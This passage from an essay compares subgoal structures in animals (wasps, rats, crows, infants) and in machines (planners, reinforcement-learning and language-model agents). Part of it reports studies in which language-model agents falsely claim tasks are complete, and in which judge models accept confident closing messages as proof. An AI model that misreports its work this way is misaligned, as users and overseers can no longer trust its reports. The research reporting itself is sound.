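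Sometimes an agent has to do something new before it can return to its old plan. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed EMERGE-Policy, a system for controlling robot arms, to handle such cases. Its planner is OpenAI's Codex, running a 2026 model. Each subgoal specifies an object, the change the robot should make and a criterion for success.

If a subgoal fails in EMERGE-Policy, the planner describes what went wrong and puts a recovery subgoal on top of a stack. For example, if a robot building a pyramid of paper cups knocks one over, the planner might add the subgoal "stand the cup upright". Once the cup is upright, this subgoal comes off the stack and the robot goes back to placing the cup. If recovery keeps failing, say twice in a row, the planner revises the main plan. GPS also returned from a subgoal to the goal above it, but EMERGE-Policy adds a limit on how long the agent keeps trying.

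Fang and colleagues compared EMERGE-Policy with the control models that produce its movements. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with changes to conditions such as lighting, layout and instructions, EMERGE-Policy succeeded in 93.9 per cent of trials, compared with 82.2 per cent for its control model, Cosmos Policy, on its own. With a different control model, π0.5, the success rate rose only from 85.7 to 88.3 per cent.

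The stack may not account for all of these gains, because EMERGE-Policy's planner had five extra cameras, the system had more time to act, and Fang and colleagues did not test it with only the stack removed. Removing the component that evaluates predicted outcomes and progress reduced success to 85.6 per cent, the largest drop from removing any single component. In tests with a real robot, the experimenters interrupted the work and took apart some of the finished pyramid. The robot succeeded in 86 per cent of these trials, compared with about 94 per cent without interference.

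*Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) offers more direct evidence about stacks. Its agent adds missing prerequisites to the stack, returns to the parent goal when a subgoal no longer serves it, and removes a goal after verifying that it is complete. The full system outperformed the baselines, but when the researchers removed either verification or failure diagnosis, performance fell, in several settings below that of an agent with no stack. Besides a stack that records where to return, an agent needs a way to determine when to return and why it left.

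### When the written plan does not control the behaviour

In SAGE, the program stores the subgoals as separate blocks, so they determine what the agent does next. In many other agents, the plan is only text that the language model can use or ignore. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow such plans, using three open models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

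The agents first wrote a plan and then acted through ReAct, a common loop in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action and looks at the result. A program compared their actions with the plan and counted a run as faithful only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, though other actions could come in between.

| Tasks | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
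| Household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The agents followed their plans more often on WebArena, another set of web tasks, although Oota and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it.

The models followed longer plans less often, as we should expect from such a strict measure. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek followed 37 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 21 per cent of plans with six or seven. If every step had the same independent chance of being followed, the second figure would be about 24 per cent, so DeepSeek was only slightly less faithful per step on the longer plans. Qwen's figure fell from 37 to 10 per cent and Gemma's from 50 to 5 per cent, much more than the extra steps would explain.

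The exact percentages are uncertain because the program's agreement with two human judges was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35. An agent may also have good reason to depart from its plan, for example when a step turns out to be blocked or unnecessary.

Writing a plan had little effect on success. DeepSeek completed 44 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48 per cent with one. On software repairs, its success fell from 38 to 36 per cent when it wrote a plan. Oota and colleagues then used programs that enforced the plan's structure. A hierarchical program, which passed each subgoal to a separate worker, raised DeepSeek's success to 84 per cent on ALFWorld and 44 per cent on software repairs.

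Another program reached 92 per cent on ALFWorld by carrying out several candidate plans and choosing the best result, which gave it more attempts than the ordinary agent. When Oota and colleagues gave the ordinary agent three attempts and the same way of choosing between them, the program still did better, but by a smaller margin.

Repeated attempts also explain much of the apparent benefit of having alternatives. With DeepSeek, 90 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks were solved by at least one of three planning methods, but retrying the hierarchical method three times solved 96 per cent. Many of the failures must have been due to chance rather than a blocked route, so persisting with one good method worked better than switching to a weaker one.

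A written plan can help or harm an agent's performance. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents using four language models. Agents given a standard plan solved more problems, and reminding them of the plan made them depart from it less. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines learned in training, which were often incomplete. Training can also help an agent get past its early subgoals. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent at first spent nearly all its time on the first two subgoals, but after training it moved through the whole sequence.

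### Moving on too early and repeating finished work

An agent that follows its plan still needs to test whether each subgoal is complete. A false positive makes it move on too early, and a false negative makes it repeat work it has already done.

Aghzal and colleagues checked by hand 50 of their model's judgements about subgoals and agreed with 41 of them, or 82 per cent. Suppose a test is wrong 18 per cent of the time, whether or not the agent has reached the subgoal. The table shows what happens after a single attempt at an easy subgoal, which the agent reaches in 70 per cent of attempts, and at a hard one, which it reaches in 30 per cent.

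| What happens | Easy subgoal | Hard subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches it and moves on | 57% | 25% |
| The agent reaches it but tries again | 13% | 5% |
| The agent misses it but moves on | 5% | 13% |
| The agent misses it and tries again | 25% | 57% |

About a third of the agent's further attempts at the easy subgoal repeat finished work, and about a third of its moves from the hard subgoal to the next one happen before the hard one is finished. The test is the same in both cases, so its main error depends on how often the agent succeeds.

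Error rates vary in real tests. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents falsely claimed success more often on easier tasks, because they stopped after very little exploration. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, false claims of success accounted for 75.8 per cent of failures among agent types that explicitly signalled completion. Other language models used as judges did not reliably catch these errors. On a set of customer-service tasks, they mistook an agent's confident closing message for evidence that it had finished.

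*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes two errors in agents that act in simulated environments. Some reported success too soon, and others used up all their allowed steps without reporting anything. Across ten models, 65 to 88 per cent of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress.

*Are We There Yet?* (2026) examines agents that operate desktop programs for blind users. In Excel, one agent created the requested sheet but did not recognise that it had finished, and kept adding more. In Word, an agent asked to save a file as a PDF chose the right format but never clicked the final "Save" button. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, stopped too early or continued without progress in 17.6 per cent of the attempts it only partly completed.

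Reducing redundant actions can make an agent more likely to stop too early. *LAMB* (2026) compares agents by how many of their actions are redundant, such as searching for an object they have already found. Only 4.66 per cent of one agent's actions were redundant, but it completed just 61.5 per cent of a set of simulated science tasks. It tended to stop early on the complicated ones, where redundant actions usually build up.

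An outside check can help when success is easy to measure. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), an agent has to produce a certain number of valid results, and a controller counts them and keeps the agent from finishing until it reaches the target. The controller doesn't stop the agent from submitting the same result twice. If a blockage made the target unreachable, the agent couldn't abandon the goal and would keep going until it ran out of steps. *Learning and Verifying Progress* (2026) describes a more flexible check for a navigation agent. When the agent signals that it has finished a subtask, a verifier decides whether it should move on, continue the same subtask or recover from a mistake.

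Newer models can still make these errors. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models controlled robots by writing code and judged whether they had completed each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. It reported success in 54 of those and in 3 of its 20 failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 37 attempts and reported success in 36 of those and in 13 of its 38 failures. About 5 per cent of Astra's reports of success were therefore false, compared with 27 per cent of Opus 5's. Both models almost always recognised a finished task, so on these tasks they were more likely to stop too early than to repeat completed work.

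## What the comparison of animals and machines shows

A cockatoo that skips a lock because the lock no longer holds anything shut behaves much like a robot that skips a push because the box is already in place. We can read in the robot's program why it skips the push, but we have to infer why the cockatoo skips the lock. The table compares the nine cases, and its last column gives the evidence that the top goal controls the behaviour and is not just a result an observer expects.

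| Case | Source of the subgoals | Steps or alternatives | Sign of failure | What the agent does next | Does the top goal control the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasps and caterpillars | Mostly inherited stages | Steps | Prey or nest lacks the expected cue | Usually returns to an earlier step, though some wasps break the loop | Not shown |
| Rats in mazes | Routes learned by exploring | Alternatives | The rat meets a barrier | Usually takes a path that avoids the blocked stretch | Not tested, because the food kept its value |
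| Mice running for shelter | An edge the mouse has already run to | Steps, with a choice of edges | None when the wall disappears | Often still runs to the old edge | Partly: mice near the shelter ran straight to it |
| Jumping spiders | Places the spider has looked at | Both | Waves push the spider back | Changes its way of crossing the water | Partly: spiders that saw leaves instead of prey never took the walkway |
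| Crows and cockatoos | Practised acts and exploration | Steps | A tool is too short or a lock won't move | Fetches another tool or tries another lock | Partly: crows probed the food frame less when it was empty |
| STRIPS and PLANEX | Search backwards from the goal | Steps | No kernel is true | Makes a new plan that rejoins the old one | Yes |
| Task-network planners | Methods that people write | Both | An action or condition fails | Tries another method, then moves up to a higher task | Yes, but as a task to carry out, not a state to check |
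| Reinforcement-learning agents | Researchers, experience or a generator | Both | Values fall, or an evaluator rejects the target | Persists, interrupts the option or picks a new target | Partly: rewards set the values, but each option has its own end |
| Language-model agents | Text that the model writes | Mostly steps | A model or program judges the result | Retries, repairs, replans or moves on by mistake | Unclear: the goal is in the instructions, but agents often stop short of it |

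The only two clear cases of control by a top goal are programs in which a person wrote down the goal or task. With an animal, and often with a trained network, researchers have to infer from behaviour how it is controlled. They may wrongly conclude that nested behaviour comes from a nested mechanism, that an agent that changes its route represents a goal, or that an agent that doesn't change its route has no goal.

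### Why nested behaviour might need a nested mechanism

Tinbergen lost confidence in much of his hierarchical theory. Richard Dawkins, who was his student at Oxford, recalls in *Growing Up in Ethology* (2009) that Tinbergen had by then disowned much of *The Study of Instinct*, under the influence of Hinde and others. Dawkins still argued in 1976 for hierarchical organisation as a "candidate principle" for ethology.

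One of his arguments used a parable by Herbert Simon about two watchmakers. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, and each time a watchmaker adds one, there is a 1 per cent chance that the telephone rings and the unfinished piece falls apart. A watchmaker who builds the watch in a single run has to add about 2.3 million parts on average to finish it. One who builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and so on, has to add only about 1,170. Evolution may likewise produce complex behaviour faster if it can build on units that already work.

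Dawkins also argued that a hierarchy lets lower centres handle local details and saves an animal from storing the same instructions several times. An animal that walks to find both food and a mate needs only one set of instructions for walking.

These are reasons to expect hierarchies in nervous systems, but they don't show that a particular animal has one. Behaviour can look nested for other reasons. A fly that has raised its front legs to clean its head is already standing on the other four, so it can easily make other front-leg movements next. Its grooming movements then fall into groups even without a command for each group. Stigmergy can keep a mud wasp's building stages in order, and Reid and Staddon's model finds detours on a map that contains no subgoals.

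### A network that makes tea

In 2004, the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut showed that a neural network could make tea and coffee without explicit subgoals. At each step, the network received information about the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, along with a copy of its own internal activity from the previous step, and produced the next action.

That copy helps when two tasks share a step. After adding sugar, the network should drink if it is making tea, but it may still have to add cream if it is making coffee. The sugar looks the same in both tasks, but the network's activity still differs depending on whether it used a tea bag or coffee grounds earlier. This also solves Lashley's problem of how a pianist who strikes the same note in different bars knows which note comes next, without a separate plan of the piece.

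Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice built a rival model in 2000. It has explicit schemas, which are stored routines for tasks and subtasks, and subgoals that link each schema to the ones below it. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) compares this approach with that of the recurrent network. The network's errors depend on the sequences it was trained on, as human errors in routine tasks depend on familiarity. Explicit goals make it easier to monitor progress and correct mistakes.

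If somebody has already opened the sugar packet, an agent with the subgoal "the packet is open" can skip that step. Botvinick and Plaut's network, by contrast, learned whole sequences, and Cooper and colleagues list the ability to handle such variations among the things they had to add to it. Training on open packets might also solve this particular problem, but an agent that checks a subgoal does not need an example of every variation.

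People also shorten routines sensibly. When adding two sugars, they keep hold of the spoon between the first and the second instead of putting it down and picking it up again. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that actions within a routine have different functions, and that people can leave out those that become redundant.

The two sides disagreed less than one would expect from their models. In 2006, Botvinick and Plaut agreed with Cooper and Shallice that a habit system and a goal-directed system interact to control action, and they intended their network to model only routine action. Cooper and colleagues compare the habit system to a horse and the goal-directed system to its rider. The horse knows which leg to move and can find its way home on a familiar road, while the rider chooses the turning at an unfamiliar crossing. Their model adds goal units to the recurrent network.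 These units can guide the network's actions, but the network depends on them less as it learns a routine.

The tea-making network shows that a nested sequence of actions is not enough evidence for explicit subgoals. Responses to unexpected changes are more informative, so we learn more from testing the cockatoos with missing locks than from seeing them open the box.

### A hierarchy that wins in simulation

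Another way to argue for hierarchy in animals is to show that it works better than the alternatives. In *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Tyrrell (1993) built a simulated world to compare theories of how animals choose what to do. He wrote that these theories could not be compared with what happens in real animals because little was known about the physiology of the relevant parts of the brain. His simulated animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, groom, sleep at home and reproduce. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

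Tyrrell's best controller, ERP, takes all these needs into account when it selects an action. Suppose that going north scores 6 for escaping a predator and 0 for reaching food, going east scores 0 and 6, and going north-east scores 4 for each. ERP can choose north-east, which is the best compromise. A controller that first selects escape as its goal and then compares only escape routes will go north.

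In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested whether a controller that makes such early decisions could still do well. Her controller, Edmund, constantly monitors a few main drives, such as fleeing and mating, but follows only one branch of the hierarchy below the most urgent drive. When that branch finishes or fails, Edmund starts again from the drive at the top. It may then retry a failed action unless a separate mechanism prevents this.

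The table gives the average number of matings in Tyrrell's four worlds, first with his original food supply and then with much less food.

| World | Edmund | ERP | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

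Edmund did significantly better in three of the four worlds and significantly worse in the other. Across all four, its lead with the original food supply was not significant, at about 8.5 matings to 8.3. With scarce food, its lead was significant, at about 8.3 to 6.1.

Both systems have a hierarchy. In ERP, higher nodes influence lower ones, but the system makes no decision until it reaches single actions. The comparison therefore tested whether an agent should commit to one need before choosing an action. Bryson also had ERP's scores as a target. She watched how her animal died, changed the program accordingly, and tried random settings for six thresholds in 4,400 trials. The best settings raised its average score by 25 per cent.

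The simulation does counter critics' claim that hierarchical controllers are too rigid for a dangerous, changing world. Edmund was also simpler than ERP: it needed 7 flexible routines and 23 action sequences, while ERP had 278 nodes besides those for sensing. Bryson argued from this that evolution, like a programmer, has to find a workable design, and that ignoring some information makes one easier to find.

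Natural selection might favour hierarchies for that reason, but the argument doesn't show that selection produced them. Evolution modifies existing nervous systems, and it may easily adjust hundreds of connections that a programmer would struggle to set by hand. The advantage of hierarchies also depends on the environment, since changing the penalties for movement was enough to reverse it.

Bryson cites digger wasps as a natural example of selective attention because they treat caterpillars as food only when hunting. The Dorset wasps' changing response to caterpillars fits this description, but a single internal switch could produce it without any hierarchy.

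### Making the food unattractive

A related problem in philosophy is that one pattern of behaviour can fit several goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. They respond mainly to light, but probably benefit from something correlated with it, such as avoiding predators. Watching them in a lake would not show whether their goal was a certain brightness or safety, but an experiment with artificial light could.

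Switching routes raises the same difficulty. The spider that changes from leaping to swimming after a failure might want to reach the atoll, or it might follow the rule "change what didn't work". To find out whether an animal acts because of the result it expects, psychologists use outcome devaluation:

1. An animal learns to perform an action, such as pressing a lever, for a certain food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by making the animal ill after it eats some.
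3. The animal can press the lever again, but no food arrives.

The experimenter compares how often an animal that no longer finds the food attractive presses the lever with how often animals that still do press it. If the first animal presses less, it must have combined what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food, because it has never received the food for pressing since the food became unattractive.

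The last stage has to take place without food, because otherwise the animal could learn from new experience that pressing now has an unpleasant result. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that even extensively trained rats quickly adjust when their presses deliver the devalued food.

A 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams showed that the amount of training can affect whether rats keep pressing a lever for food they have come to associate with illness. Some rats made 100 presses rewarded with sugar pellets, and others made 500. Adams then gave some rats in each group injections that made them ill after they ate the pellets. In a later test without pellets, the illness reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewarded presses but not in those with 500. The longer training seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

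The psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses two criteria for goal-directed action: the animal responds to devaluation of the result, and it responds to changes in whether the action causes that result. Okasha considers the second criterion too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn such causal relations. But the two criteria are useful because they separate knowledge of a route from the value of its end. The table shows how four mechanisms would respond to each kind of change.

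| Mechanism | A route closes | The food loses its value, and the test is without food |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that weakens with each failure | Switches after enough failures | Behaves as if the food were still attractive |
| The rule "change what didn't work" | Switches after one failure | Behaves as if the food were still attractive |
| A successor representation | Repeats old mistakes until it relearns the route | Responds to the new value |
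| A search through a map for valued places | Switches once the map is correct | Responds to the new value |

An agent can therefore switch routes without representing the value of its goal, or represent that value and still fail to switch. None of the experiments in the five animal cases used outcome devaluation. Wimpenny's work with crows came closest, but the experimenters removed the food instead of changing its value.

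Tolman and Honzik's maze could combine the two tests. After the usual training, the experimenter would give some of the rats, while in their home cages, an aversion to the food, then put the block at B and leave the goal box empty. If these rats turned to path 3 as readily as the others, their choice would show that they knew the maze, but not that the food's value controlled what they did. A similar test for a language-model agent would be to tell it halfway through a task that the user no longer needs the result, and see whether it continues with its remaining subgoals.

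### Habits as parts of a plan

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a devalued food has not necessarily formed a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that researchers usually take the absence of a difference between two groups as proof of a habit. The rat might instead be confused, forget what the lever does, or fail to connect the lever with the food's new value.

They also propose that habits can serve goals. With practice, several actions may join into a "chunk" that the animal selects as a single unit. A rat that often presses a lever and then goes to the food tray may come to treat the two as one action. It evaluates the whole chunk before it starts, then performs the parts without checking the result of each. If an experimenter devalues the result of one part, the animal may still perform that part because it no longer evaluates it separately.

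Ostlund and colleagues found signs of this in rats. After the food was devalued, the rats pressed less overall, but presses followed by an approach to the tray declined less than presses on their own. The same rat could thus perform the same movement in two ways, and the presses on their own were more sensitive to the food's value.

Balleine and Dezfouli report similar evidence from people. Participants first chose between two options, each of which usually led to its own slot machine but occasionally led to the other one. They then chose one of the machine's two arms. If a trial had brought a reward and they repeated their first choice on the next, they also tended to repeat the same arm, even if they had arrived at the other machine. They did not do this after changing their first choice, as they would have if they were treating the two machines as the same. They seem to have selected both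 movements together before they knew which machine would appear.

Reaction times support this explanation. After a reward, people made the second choice in less than 379 milliseconds when they completed the old sequence, and in more than 437 when they didn't. The difference wasn't significant after unrewarded trials, so the time needed to change arms doesn't explain it. A model in which a goal-directed system selects such sequences also fitted both choices better than models that treated every choice separately.

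Another experiment suggests that a cue can trigger an action before the action's goal has any influence. Rats learned to perform one action for one food and then a second action for a second food, always in that order. The experimenters stopped rewarding the actions until the rats gave up both, then gave them some of the first food for free. The rats responded with the second action, which had always followed the first food in training. Making the first food unattractive did not weaken this effect. In related tests, devaluing the food that an action earned made rats perform that action less vigorously, although the cue still triggered it.

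The value of a goal can therefore matter even when a cue starts each step, as a cue does in the mud wasp. But these experiments are no reason to think the wasp has such a goal, because nobody has shown that the value of a finished funnel affects her building. A chunk of movements would not explain why some mice kept running to the edge of a missing wall either, because they reached it by different turns.

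Many researchers disagree with Balleine and Dezfouli's account and think that habits and goal-directed control compete. Some brain evidence supports this view. In rats, for example, inactivating a region needed for habits can make even extensively trained actions goal-directed again. Balleine and Dezfouli reply that habits are fast, so removing them may just give the slower goal-directed system time to act.

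### Good reasons not to switch

An agent that doesn't switch may have no alternative or may not detect the failure. It may also do better by persisting. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, give three reasons why people might benefit from sticking to a goal:

- Comparing goals and switching between them takes mental effort.
- Commitment protects a long-term goal from passing temptations.
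- A concrete goal can motivate a person when the reasons for it are distant or abstract, as when a footballer who plays to stay healthy tries to score.

People often persist with a goal even before they have invested anything in it. In one study, adults and children chose between two goals and saw the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice after seeing the costs. They had not yet invested anything, so the usual sunk-cost explanation does not apply.

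In another study, people working towards a goal increasingly ignored information about better alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. This could make sense because comparing alternatives takes effort. Suppose a comparison takes 1 unit of effort and finding a better goal is worth 6. If all is going well and the chance of finding one is 10 per cent, the comparison gains 0.6 units on average, which is less than the effort it takes. If a setback raises the chance to 50 per cent, the comparison gains 3 units and is worthwhile. An agent can therefore save effort by monitoring its current goal and considering others only after a setback.

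Holton and colleagues write about people, and leave open whether other species show the same commitment and how it applies to subgoals. The people in these studies hold on to a goal but are flexible about the means. A cook who can't find lasagne sheets in the usual shop, for instance, may drive to another one instead of choosing a different dish. The mice, however, kept using an outdated means while a direct route to their goal was open. Saving effort might explain both behaviours, but nobody has shown this for the mice.

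Infants give a clearer example of failing to switch while still having a goal. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama discuss an experiment devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there. The adult then hides the toy in a second place while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant searches the first place again.

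The infant still seems to want the toy. After an unsuccessful search, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find it. They also make fewer errors if they stand up for the new search after sitting for the earlier ones. One explanation for the errors is that the memory of the earlier movement overrides a weaker memory of where the toy is now.

Repetition can help an agent reach a goal, as when someone knocks on a door several times, but Barandiaran and Rama distinguish this from blind repetition, which never responds to its results. On their account, a goal-directed agent that fails will adjust its attempt, try another means, or drop the goal for something that makes sense given its other goals. By this standard, the web agent that alternated between clicking a menu and failing to choose from it was repeating itself blindly, although it had a written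 goal.

Okasha adds that people sometimes change their goal or give up when an action fails. Switching to another means is therefore not required for having had a goal, just as it does not prove there was one.

### Goals that serve several others

One action can serve several goals at once, but the common model places each subgoal under a single higher goal. Barandiaran and Rama therefore describe goals as a "heterarchy", a network in which goals can connect across branches as well as up and down. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had used the word in 1945 for preferences that run in a circle, so that no option ranks highest.

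Suppose a host goes out to buy ginger ale because he is thirsty and his guest likes it. If the shop has none, tap water would quench his thirst but be a poor way to welcome the guest. An observer who knew only about the thirst would think the host was failing to take an obvious alternative. In a network of goals, a replacement has to serve every goal the original served, or the agent has to find a separate means for each.

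This makes it harder to infer a fallback order from behaviour. A host who passes a tap and walks on to a second shop may be following a fixed list of shops or looking for the nearest place that meets both needs. Removing one need would help distinguish these explanations. If the guest goes home and the host then drinks tap water, the guest was part of the reason the host walked on.

Barandiaran and Rama's simplified diagram still has a most general goal at the top of the hierarchy, which is to maintain the agent's whole organisation of habits and skills. No single habit or skill corresponds to this goal. It depends on how all of them support one another, so it is not a command from which the agent derives its other goals.

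Bryson's simulated animal shows that even a strict hierarchy of control doesn't need a top goal. Edmund's program starts from a collection of drives labelled "life". Such collections seldom have a goal of their own and only determine which drive gets attention next. Tyrrell's measure scores the animal by its number of matings, but no part of the program tries to maximise that number. An observer who inferred such a goal from the animal's success would be mistaken about how the program works.

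Barandiaran and Rama see a more basic difference between machines and animals. They argue that a designer or user gives an artefact its goals, and that failure means nothing to the machine because its own continued organisation doesn't depend on the result. This definition is stricter than one based on varying the means to reach an end, which PLANEX meets. Blocking a door can't test whether PLANEX meets the stricter definition, because that depends on what failure does to the robot, not on which route it takes next.
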